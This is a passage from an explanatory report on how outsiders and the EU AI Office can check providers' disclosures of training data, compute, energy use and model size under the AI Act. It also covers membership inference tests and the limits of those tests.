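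The low grades reflect specific complaints. In August the Lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawls, though the template asks for the domains. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not say which edition, so a newspaper can't check whether its articles were in it. Some wording is noncommittal. For example, Microsoft writes that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so a rightsholder can't tell whether it filtered anything.

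Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI placed Grok 4.5 in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. The bands often group very different models together, so even a full answer can provide little information. This is a weakness of the template, which xAI filled in as instructed.

The grading is also stricter than the law. Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more information, so a C does not by itself show a breach. SpeakLeash lost points for listing its public datasets by referring readers to outside papers, even though anyone can open them. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, which the template asks relatively little about. Correctness is one of the criteria, but graders can only check a published summary against other public information,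 so a fluent and complete summary could earn an A even if it were false.

### References to the Act on Hugging Face

The Index and the Lab concentrate on well-known companies, but the Act also covers small developers who share models on platforms such as Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) examines how these developers have responded, using every public repository created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026. The data include more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages on which owners describe a model, dataset or application), over a million discussions and more than 70 million records of changes.

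They searched this material for four terms, including "AI Act" and the regulation's number, 2024/1689. Two people then independently classified each of the 2,000 matching cards by hand and agreed on 95% of them. The manual step was necessary because the abbreviation "AIA" alone produced 1,400 false matches across all the material, many from projects on Arosi, a language whose international code is "aia".

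Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033%, actually referred to the Act. About 1,130 of these made a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or a paragraph. Some owners declared that their model complied, while others passed the responsibility to users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that such statements focus on who is responsible and rarely explain how the owner achieved compliance, which makes them almost impossible to check.

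Users of the platform have not filled the gap. In fifteen discussions, users alleged a breach of the Act, but one person opened ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three cases.

The 0.033% figure is not a compliance rate. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues write that the absence of a mention of the Act "does not imply non-compliance". Most of the repositories hold datasets, demonstrations or narrow models to which the duties for general-purpose models don't apply. A developer can also publish a proper copyright policy without naming the Act. The search covered only English text and missed private repositories and those that require permission to access.

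Energy use is a clearer example of omission on Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 98,000 models, and the records of only 19 include energy consumption. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model. Many owners may never have measured their models' energy use, and some are exempt from documenting it. Anyone checking a provider's energy figure against those of similar models will still find almost nothing to compare it with.

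### Figures that were withdrawn or wrong

There is much less evidence of false statements. The clearest case of a provider going back on published figures is a withdrawal by the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. In 2024 it told the Index team that it had trained its flagship model with 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it disclosed neither compute nor energy for its flagship. Wan and colleagues noticed this by comparing the two editions. AI21 still had the third-highest total score in 2025, so a reader looking only at the ranking would have missed the change.

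The withdrawal doesn't mean that the earlier figures were wrong. Together they imply between 220 and 290 billion operations per joule, which is at least plausible because recent AI chips can reach that rate in practice. This check requires both the compute and energy figures, so outsiders can't do it when a company stops publishing them.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found a mistake in Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3. The template has one field for synthetic data (text that other AI models wrote) from models on the market and another for data from models that are not. Hugging Face left out the first field and put its contents in the second, so a literal reader would conclude that none of the models was on the market. This was almost certainly a clerical error in one of the better summaries, and the researchers could catch it because anyone can look up whether a model is on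 the market.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a legal error in a model card collected in September 2026. Its owner claimed that the model fell outside the rules because the Act's threshold for general-purpose models was 10²³ operations. The Act contains no such threshold, and the number comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, which use it as an indication.

In none of these cases did a provider correct a false compute or energy figure it had published. Such corrections may be rare because the figures are usually right, or because nobody can tell when they are wrong. If providers had published 200 figures, a tenth of them false, and outsiders could check one in twenty, they would expose one error on average (200 × 0.1 × 0.05). If all the figures were correct, they would expose none. Finding one error or none therefore does little to show whether a tenth of the figures are false or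 all are correct. Disputes over benchmark scores are more common, largely because outsiders can rerun many of the tests.

Some inaccuracies probably come from ignorance. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, supervised leading developers for two years and concluded that many of them do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. The regulator dealt with the companies directly, so its finding is better evidence than any grading of public documents. Such a company may answer the form's questions about its data in good faith and still be wrong. Several developers improved their practices, or promised to, after the regulator engaged with them.

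An accurate figure can also mislead. Meta's model card for Llama 4 reports training emissions of 1,999 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent when calculated from the electricity grids where the training took place, and zero when Meta's purchases of clean energy are counted. If a provider published only the zero, the figure would be accurate, but readers would learn nothing about how much electricity the model consumed.

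### What public silence can and cannot prove

All these studies rest on public material, whereas most of the Act's documentation is confidential. Anthropic met none of the Index's nine compute indicators, but it may have a precise figure for every current model ready for the AI Office. What an outsider can conclude from a gap depends on which document is missing:

| What the public cannot find | What follows |
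|---|---|
| Training compute or energy | nothing, because the provider owes these figures only to the authorities |
| Technical documentation of an open-source model without systemic risk | nothing, because the provider is exempt |
| Summary of a Model Report | little, because the provider publishes it only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Training-content summary, model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | nothing until 2 August 2027 |
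| Training-content summary, newer model | a probable breach, unless another model's summary covers it or the searcher missed it |

A searcher who doesn't find a provider's summary may well have missed it. The Lab had to do a lot of manual searching to find the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and OpenAI's is on a general help page about the Act, separate from the model's other documentation. A provider can fix this quickly by adding a link to its summary.

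Publishing information doesn't prove compliance. IBM, for example, could disclose every fact in the Index and still fail to give the AI Office a complete answer to a request.

Only the AI Office can find out how many providers leave the energy field at "N/A", or how often a reported compute figure conflicts with the job logs. It could publish these counts annually without naming companies, which should be compatible with its duty of confidentiality. The public would then have its first evidence about the accuracy of providers' documents, and companies that report carefully could cite it.

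## Estimating training compute, energy use and model size from outside

Researchers, journalists and downstream providers can't demand the job logs behind a provider's compute figure, as the AI Office can, so they estimate the figure from what the company has published, what reporters have learned about its chips, and how the model behaves. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable AI models, publishes the best-known estimates. Its two main methods are the same ones the Commission describes for providers.

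### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of decimal numbers) that chips carry out to train a model. The hardware method starts from the machines. The European Commission (2025) expresses it as a formula in its guidelines for providers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips reached. Chips fall well short of peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and each other. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the database, utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%.

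Suppose journalists report that a company trained a model for 90 days on about 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so at 35% utilisation the run took about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The journalists could easily be wrong by 30% about the number of chips, and utilisation could plausibly be between 25% and 45%.

| Chips | Utilisation | Days | Training compute (operations) |
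|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35% | 90 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 7,000 | 25% | 90 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 13,000 | 45% | 90 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 7,000 | 25% | 60 | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |

The lowest and highest 90-day estimates differ by a factor of more than three, so outside estimates of this kind are too imprecise for the Model Documentation Form. The form asks providers for at least two significant figures, so an entry of 2.7 × 10²⁵ implies a value between 2.65 and 2.75 × 10²⁵. However, the provider's own figure may be less precise than that. When a company works out whether its model meets the thresholds in the guidelines, the Commission accepts any estimate that the company judges accurate to within 30%. If the company entered such an estimate as 2.7 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5 × 10²⁵.

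The most important threshold is 10²⁵ operations, above which Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk. All three 90-day estimates are above it, so an outsider who is sure of the duration could conclude that the presumption applies, even if they know the compute only to within a factor of three. But with 7,000 chips at 25% utilisation, the run takes 66 days to cross the threshold, and companies seldom announce when a training run began.

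The arithmetic method doesn't need any information about the machines. It multiplies the number of parameters (P) by the number of training tokens (D) and by six:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as in the hardware example. If an outsider has the information for both methods and the two estimates agree, that is good evidence that they are right, because the methods have no inputs in common.

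Epoch prefers the arithmetic method when it has enough information, because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation. But the formula holds only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count. If an eighth of the 300 billion parameters were active at a time, the total would fall to about 3.4 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

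The two methods can also give very different estimates for the same model. The Commission worked through eight unnamed models to illustrate the formulas. For "Model H", which has one billion parameters, the Commission took 370,000 chip-hours from the model card, assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ operations. By the arithmetic method, a dense model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach the same total, three times the largest token count among the other models in the list (36 trillion). The chips probably ran far below 50% of their peak, or spent much of their time on something other than ordinary training. An outsider using the same model card could easily overestimate the compute several times over.

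Outsiders and providers may also be counting different things. The legal threshold applies to cumulative compute, which the European Commission interprets as including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for evaluations, failed experiments or training a larger "parent" model that the new model learned from does not count. Epoch records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its figure for a model could be correct by its own definition but well below the cumulative compute relevant to the legal threshold.

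### How Epoch AI's estimates have held up

Epoch's database contains both training compute figures published by developers and Epoch's own estimates. A regulator who compares a provider's documentation with the database may therefore be comparing the provider's figure with itself. The database has a field that records how Epoch arrived at some of its estimates, and anyone using the database as a check should look there first.

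When the developer has published little, Epoch makes assumptions or compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. To make the comparison, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute for each benchmark, then uses the curve to estimate the model's compute from its score. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of a new one. Epoch limits this error by comparing a model only with others of similar efficiency.

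Epoch also gives each entry a confidence label, which stands for a band that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The last column below, derived from these bands, shows how large an estimate must be for its whole band to lie above 10²⁵.

| Epoch's label | Width of the band | Smallest estimate that is clearly above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 10²⁶ |
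| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The labels are crude because each reflects the least certain of three values (compute, size and amount of data). Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, since it had to piece together the model's training time and hardware from second-hand reports.

The accuracy of training compute estimates is hard to judge because few developers that withheld a compute figure at release seem to have published it later. Epoch AI does show that the arithmetic works when the inputs are public. It calculated 210 million parameters from the published architecture of the original 2017 transformer, close to the 213 million reported in the transformer paper. For a closed model, however, the guesses about hardware and training duration matter much more than the arithmetic.

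The best-known comparison of an outside estimate with a provider's later disclosure concerns the energy used to answer questions. In February 2025 Epoch estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the figure widely cited at the time. Four months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average query used about 0.34 watt-hours. The two figures match closely, but Altman's is weak confirmation because he didn't explain how OpenAI had measured the energy use or what the figure covered.

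### What outsiders can say about the closed models of 2026

Epoch AI now publishes more about companies than about individual models. In early December 2026, none of the ten most recent titles in its *Our latest work* was about the training compute of a single model. One estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. At 35% utilisation, the whole fleet would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, which is a rough ceiling for any training run of that length. About 3,700 of the chips, or 0.2% of the fleet, would be enough to pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the same period. On this estimate, OpenAI could train many models above the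 threshold, but the size of its fleet can't be used to identify which of its models exceed it.

A company's spending is an equally poor guide to the training compute of a single model. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. An outsider who treated the whole budget as one training run would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

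Outsiders can sometimes tell which of two models used more training compute without knowing the figure for either. Epoch AI (2025) judged it very likely that GPT-4.5 had used more than its successor, GPT-5, though it called the exact numbers uncertain. It attributed the difference to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training that follows the main pass over a large body of text. This shift makes the arithmetic method less useful, because post-training can involve large amounts of text that the model generates itself, and outsiders have no good way to count those tokens.

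Even a rough estimate can show that the very largest models exceed the compute threshold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", one of Anthropic's most capable. If that estimate were too high by a factor of 31, the true figure would be about 4.2 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold. Outside estimates are least useful for models near the threshold, whose developers gain most from a slightly lower figure.

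The number of models far above the 10²⁵ threshold is growing quickly. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ operations, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. It counts only models whose compute it can estimate, so the true number may be higher. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would again leave more models close to it, so outside estimates could show conclusively for fewer models whether they exceed it.

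### Energy used in training

The hardware method can also estimate electricity use. Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the rated power of one chip, by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by a factor for cooling and other data-centre losses, which it puts at 1.08 for 2025. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would need about 13.8 megawatts and would use roughly 29,700 megawatt-hours over 90 days.

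This formula gives peak power, and real chips usually draw less. If only 7,000 chips ran at an average of 60% of peak power, the total would drop to about 12,500 megawatt-hours. With 13,000 chips at full power, it would be about 38,600. The range is again about threefold, but utilisation matters less for energy than for compute because a chip waiting for data still draws power.

Dividing the two central estimates gives about 250 billion operations per joule. The AI Office could do the same calculation for any provider that fills in both fields on the form. If a provider reported 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations but only 3,000 megawatt-hours, its figures would imply ten times that efficiency, and the Office could reasonably ask for the meter readings.

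Published figures for comparison are scarce and old. *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) still illustrates the energy used in training with an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, a model from 2020.

A provider that rents its computers may not have meter readings, and the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* accepts "N/A" if the provider cannot estimate its energy use. Neither the provider nor an independent researcher then knows the figure. The only good evidence is held by a cloud or hardware company, which has no duty to document the model and which the AI Office can't question under Article 91.

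The form also requires providers to report training time in hardware days and the type of chip. Its example includes 2 × 10⁵ H100 days, which Epoch's formula converts to at most about 6,600 megawatt-hours. A provider that has filled in the hardware days can therefore nearly always estimate its energy use, and the form expressly allows estimates based on computing resources. The AI Office should question an "N/A" for energy when the hardware field is complete.

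The exemption has critics in the European Parliament. MLex's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* reports that the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky criticised the code for lacking enforceable energy requirements. Providers could solve much of the problem of missing energy figures by writing access to meter readings into their cloud contracts. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it cannot attribute a missing figure to a supplier.

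### Energy used to answer questions

The Act's documentation covers the energy used for training, but answering users' questions may use more over a model's life. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a benchmark of the power models draw while answering, cites a 2019 Amazon Web Services report that put the share used for answering at over 90%. That report predates today's chatbots, so the figure may no longer hold.

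Anyone with the right hardware can measure an open-weight model's energy use directly. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) did this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received 64 tokens of input and produced 256 tokens of output. Energy use rose almost in proportion to model size (R² = 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and nearly all of it went to generating the output. These results are strong, but they cover one family of small models on known hardware, and the most capable closed models are probably hundreds of times larger.

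Researchers usually start from response time when they estimate a closed model's energy use. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) adds the delay before the first word to the time spent writing the answer, then multiplies the total by the power of the assumed hardware and by data-centre overhead. Suppose a model starts answering after one second and then writes 300 tokens in three seconds. If the request accounts for one kilowatt of server power, it uses about 1.2 watt-hours, including overhead. But providers process many users' requests together. If a provider fits four times as many requests onto the same machines, each one uses about 0.3 watt-hours, and the user may notice no difference in speed.

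*How Hungry is AI?* accounts for uncertain response times by calculating a range of estimates for each model. The accuracy of that range depends on assumptions about the hardware and how it is shared, which response times alone can't confirm.

Two papers try to replace some of those assumptions with measurements. *This Is Taking Too Long* (2026) compares the response times of commercial models with those of models running on the researchers' own machines, and infers from the match which chips the provider uses. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) measures the time and energy that open-weight models use for many combinations of input and output length. It then estimates a commercial model's energy use from the local set-up whose timing matches it best.

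This is better than guessing the hardware, but two machines can take the same time and draw very different amounts of power. *This Is Taking Too Long* itself calls robust energy estimates for closed models "impossible" because companies reveal so little about their data centres. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which calculates energy from a model's size and the properties of H100 chips, says its estimates don't replace physical measurement. Neither method has been checked against meter readings from a commercial data centre, which would show how large its errors are.

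Companies can meter their own energy use, and a few have published results. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve and data-centre overhead. When Google counted only the active AI chips, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours, so the choice of what to include changed the result by a factor of 2.4. The median also gives little information about long or complex requests, which may use far more energy, and only Google can check the figure against its meters.

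Mistral involved more outside organisations in its July 2025 life-cycle analysis, which it prepared with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. Mistral reported 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months, and 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer. Google reported 0.03 grams for its median prompt, or 38 times less.

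The gap is weak evidence of which company is more efficient, because the answers differ in length and Google's calculation accounts for its clean energy purchases. Mistral's process is the closest in this field to a financial audit, with outsiders examining figures that only the company could supply. However, its headline results covered emissions, water and raw material use, so they wouldn't fill the form's field for megawatt-hours.

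### The missing official method

The Commission could settle many of these differences through Article 53(5), which allows it to adopt binding rules on measurement. The article, as reproduced in EduVerse's *General-purpose AI models*, specifically mentions the points of Annex XI on compute and energy. The 2025 guidelines already cover much of how to measure compute, though they are not binding. No comparable guidance exists for energy, including on whether to count cooling, failed runs or the chips' idle time.

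Binding rules on energy don't seem close. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February that prioritised a review of the compute threshold and listed energy reporting among the items to set aside. It was unclear whether this ruled out new energy rules in 2026.

Work on a method has continued at a lower level. In April the Commission opened a consultation for a study of AI energy use, and the consultation ran until 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that it asked developers and their suppliers which data they could obtain. The answers should help with the "N/A" problem, since these companies hold the missing data. The study may also lead to an energy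 label for models, although MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* notes that the Act provides no legal basis for one.

France's telecoms regulator, Arcep (2025), backed a common method for the largest providers so that people can compare models. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body with an interest in the outcome because it promotes its own metric for AI's carbon footprint, criticises the Act for ignoring the emissions from making the hardware and for keeping energy figures from the public. A life-cycle metric would need still more data from suppliers, however. The Commission could start with a narrower rule that defines which computing jobs belong to the training run and requires providers to report the electricity those jobs used, including cooling. That would make providers' figures comparable and give outside auditors a clearly defined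 quantity to check.

### Inferring the size of a closed model

Parameter counts should be easier to estimate than energy use, because size affects how a model behaves. Larger models generally take more computing power to run, so outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price and speed. But the price also reflects a profit margin or a subsidy, and speed depends on the chips and on how many requests share them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

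Some guesses rest on even weaker evidence. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, assumed that Anthropic's Mythos runs on a particular Google chip and inferred from the chips' memory that the model might have 10 trillion parameters. The estimate has no basis if Anthropic uses different hardware.

Li tries to estimate a model's size without relying on hardware, by testing how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. A model can work out a sum, but it has to store a fact such as the year a small museum opened, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size.

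To test the method, Li predicted the size of each model from the others. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% band for a new model extends about a factor of three in either direction. For an estimate of 600 billion parameters, that band runs from about 200 billion to 1.8 trillion, which spans three of the eight size ranges on the documentation form. The method is therefore too imprecise to fill in even the coarse version of the field that downstream providers receive. Li acknowledges that it also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer many questions for safety reasons.

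*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it predicts the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in how well models predict them should mainly reflect how much each model can remember. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 dense open-weight models, with a good fit (R² = 0.95). A second test compares two models to find the larger. About 90% of its verdicts that one model was larger were correct (precision), and it found about 90% of the true differences (recall).

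Nikolić presents the results as lower bounds. This claim is more modest than Li's and easier to defend, because a large model can still have memorized *Alice* poorly. The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested.

Neither method gives a reliable estimate of training compute from model size. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge tracks its total parameters better than its active ones, but the arithmetic method needs the active ones. The LessWrong commenter estimates that about one in eight parameters was active in GPT-4, against one in thirty in the open-weight model Kimi K2. For a model with 3 trillion total parameters, those ratios give 375 billion or 100 billion active parameters, so the compute estimate also differs by a factor of almost four. The number of training tokens would also be unknown.

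Both methods also assume that the developer isn't trying to defeat them. Nikolić states this assumption openly. If the AI Office used memorised text to check reported sizes, a provider that had misreported its model's size could train the model to misquote *Alice*. The Office doesn't need such a test, because it can count the parameters exactly if it obtains the weights. Inferred sizes are more useful to downstream providers and researchers, who have no right to the exact figure.

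Li's questions may be more useful for detecting whether two models share an origin. Models that give the same wrong answer to an obscure question probably do, and Li uses this overlap to distinguish models that share weights from models that a company trained from scratch. Outsiders could apply the test to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol to help judge whether one training-content summary can cover both.

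## Checking what a model was trained on

The AI Office cannot recover a list of training texts from a model's weights. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly for each text, without recording which text caused which adjustment. Checking whether a developer used a particular novel or news archive therefore requires consulting the developer's records or looking for traces in the model or in web server logs.

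### What the summary template covers

The public's main source is the training-content summary, for which providers must use the Commission's template. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the level of detail depends on where the data came from:

| Source of the data | What the provider publishes |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
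| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | whether it has any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites that the provider crawled | crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users of the provider's services | whether it used their data, and from which services |
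| Output of other AI models | names of those on the market, and a description of any others |

The provider also puts the amount of each type of data into one of three size bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A final part covers how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The thresholds leave large gaps. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type the provider used. A provider that used 50 public text datasets of equal size would have 2% in each and would not have to name any of them. Common Crawl also counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relies on it instead of its own crawler does not have to list domains. A newspaper checking for its articles then has to search Common Crawl, usually without knowing which edition the provider used.

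If a provider's own crawler collected text from 5 million domains, its list would name 10% of them, or 500,000. Small companies may list only 5% of the domains they crawled or 1,000, whichever is lower. A regional newspaper whose domain is not listed cannot tell from the list whether the provider used its content. The European Commission recommends that providers tell such a newspaper if it asks, but answering is voluntary.

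The Commission justifies this level of detail by saying that the Act requires only a summary, which must allow for trade secrets. The AI Office will check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, "without performing a work-by-work assessment". It can therefore fine a company for omitting the list of domains, but it won't tell authors whether their books were in the training data.

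### What rights holders and researchers want to know

EU copyright law allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. A newspaper that opted out in 2023 would want to show that a developer copied its articles after the opt-out, from a site the opt-out covered. A test on the finished model can at best show that the articles were in the training data.

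Publishers doubt they can show even that much. News Media Europe (2026), which represents press publishers, told the Commission that its members "have no means to establish, let alone prove" that an AI company has taken in their content. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for providers to supply a detailed list of all the copyright-protected content they had trained on, wherever the training took place (Eunews, 2026). The British technology law society SCL commented in *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* that this "doesn't sound entirely realistic". A list of works would be hard to compile because nearly every web page contains copyrighted material, often with no named author. A list of web addresses would be much easier, since crawlers have to record the addresses they visit.

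Researchers often want to know whether a public benchmark's questions were in the training data, because a model that has seen the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. The template has no field for this information, and the companies in the Transparency Index did not disclose it voluntarily.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a text was in a model's training set. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training on a text raises the probabilities of the tokens in that text. The tester runs the text through the model, averages the log probabilities of the text's tokens, and flags the text if the average is above a chosen threshold.

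A model gives predictable text high probabilities whether or not the text was in its training data. A weather report full of stock phrases may get higher probabilities than an unusual poem that the model was trained on. Testers can correct for this with a reference model, ideally the same model trained without the text. If the suspect model gives the text clearly higher probabilities than the reference model does, its developer probably trained it on the text.

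Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built that ideal comparison with OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and recipe. They repeated the 50-billion-token training stage that follows the main run and swapped in 7,814 documents. A coin flip chose each document from a pair of the same kind, with similar length and difficulty. The institute's own run had used the same data in the same order apart from the swapped passages, so its model served as the one that had not seen them.

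The main result is based on 4,832 pairs of documents that appeared once, after a search of 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data to make sure it contained neither document in a pair. Training on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. In 85% of pairs, the probability rose more for the document used in training than for its partner, so training leaves a measurable trace.

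That trace is too small and uneven to identify most individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the used ones. A refined version that allowed for the noise in each document caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6%, hardly better than flagging documents at random.

Detection depends heavily on the kind of text. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition matters even more. The test caught 79% of papers that appeared eight times, though this figure rests on only about 100 pairs. A famous novel with many copies online is therefore much easier to detect than a local news story.

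The trace a document leaves also fades as training continues. Documents used in roughly the first sixth of the stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Texts used only in the much longer main run may leave an even weaker trace. Larger models generally memorize more of their training data, however, so the detection rate could be higher for a leading commercial model than for one with a billion parameters.

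Outsiders rarely have the access that these tests need. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, note that commercial interfaces typically return only the generated text, without the probabilities. They propose a method that repeatedly samples a model's answers and scores those instead. A suitable reference model is harder to replace than the probabilities. Banaei and colleagues found that a model from a second run of the same training recipe worked almost as well as the ideal reference, and that an earlier public version of the model worked much worse. Outsiders can use neither substitute if a company keeps its recipe and earlier versions private.

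### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 documents, of which the developer used 100. A test that catches 20% of the used documents and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900 will produce 20 correct accusations and 9 false ones. That means 31% of the accusations are wrong, and the publisher can't tell which. The catch rates from the OLMo experiment give these results for the same 1,000 documents:

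| Test | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (catches 20%) | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| Best test without a reference model | at most 1.6 | 9 | at least 85% |
| Ideal reference model, documents seen once | 3.8 | 9 | 70% |
| Ideal reference model, papers seen eight times | 79 | 9 | 10% |

The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many of the documents the developer used, which the publisher doesn't know. If the developer had used only 10 of the 1,000, the test that catches 20% of used documents would produce 2 correct accusations and about 10 false ones, so 83% would be wrong.

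### Whether a test can prove training on one text

The 1% false-positive rate in these examples is disputed. This rate is the share of texts that the test would flag if the developer had not trained on them. To measure it for a given article, a tester needs models that resemble the suspect model but are known not to have been trained on that article. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that outsiders can't obtain such models, and so can't reliably estimate the risk of a false accusation.

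Testers often measure the false-positive rate on texts published after the model's training ended, since the developer can't have used those. But newer texts also differ in other ways, such as the people and events they mention. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and others in which simple classifiers told older and newer texts apart better than the best published membership tests, without using the model. A membership test may therefore look accurate only because it detects differences between older and newer texts.

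In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that the team had kept out of the training data also became about 4% more probable per token, presumably because the model was trained on so many other papers. This increase was nearly twice the additional increase from training on a paper once. A newspaper that compared a new model with an older one could therefore easily mistake training on its competitors' articles for training on its own.

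Supporters of the method think better statistics can solve part of this. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that a low average error rate guarantees nothing about any single accusation. It proposes controlling the expected share of errors among all the texts a test identifies as training data. If a publisher set that share at 5%, about 5 of every 100 texts it identified would be errors.

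Limiting the share of errors does not add evidence when there is little. Banaei and colleagues set a similar limit of 5%, and their basic test identified no documents, even when half of the candidates had been in the training data. The refined test identified about 54 of the 4,832 used documents. Both trials also relied on thousands of similar documents that the team knew had not been used in training, which a publisher would struggle to assemble.

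Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger, because the noise in individual documents averages out. With the ideal reference model, 13 pairs of used and unused documents were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the earlier public version as the reference, it took 87 pairs. A publisher could create the unused documents for these pairs by choosing articles at random and keeping them offline, but few editors would hold back news for this.

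On this evidence, membership inference can support a claim that a developer trained on a newspaper's archive if the model is fairly open and the newspaper has good comparison texts, but it can't prove that a closed model's developer used one particular article.

### Passages a model can recite

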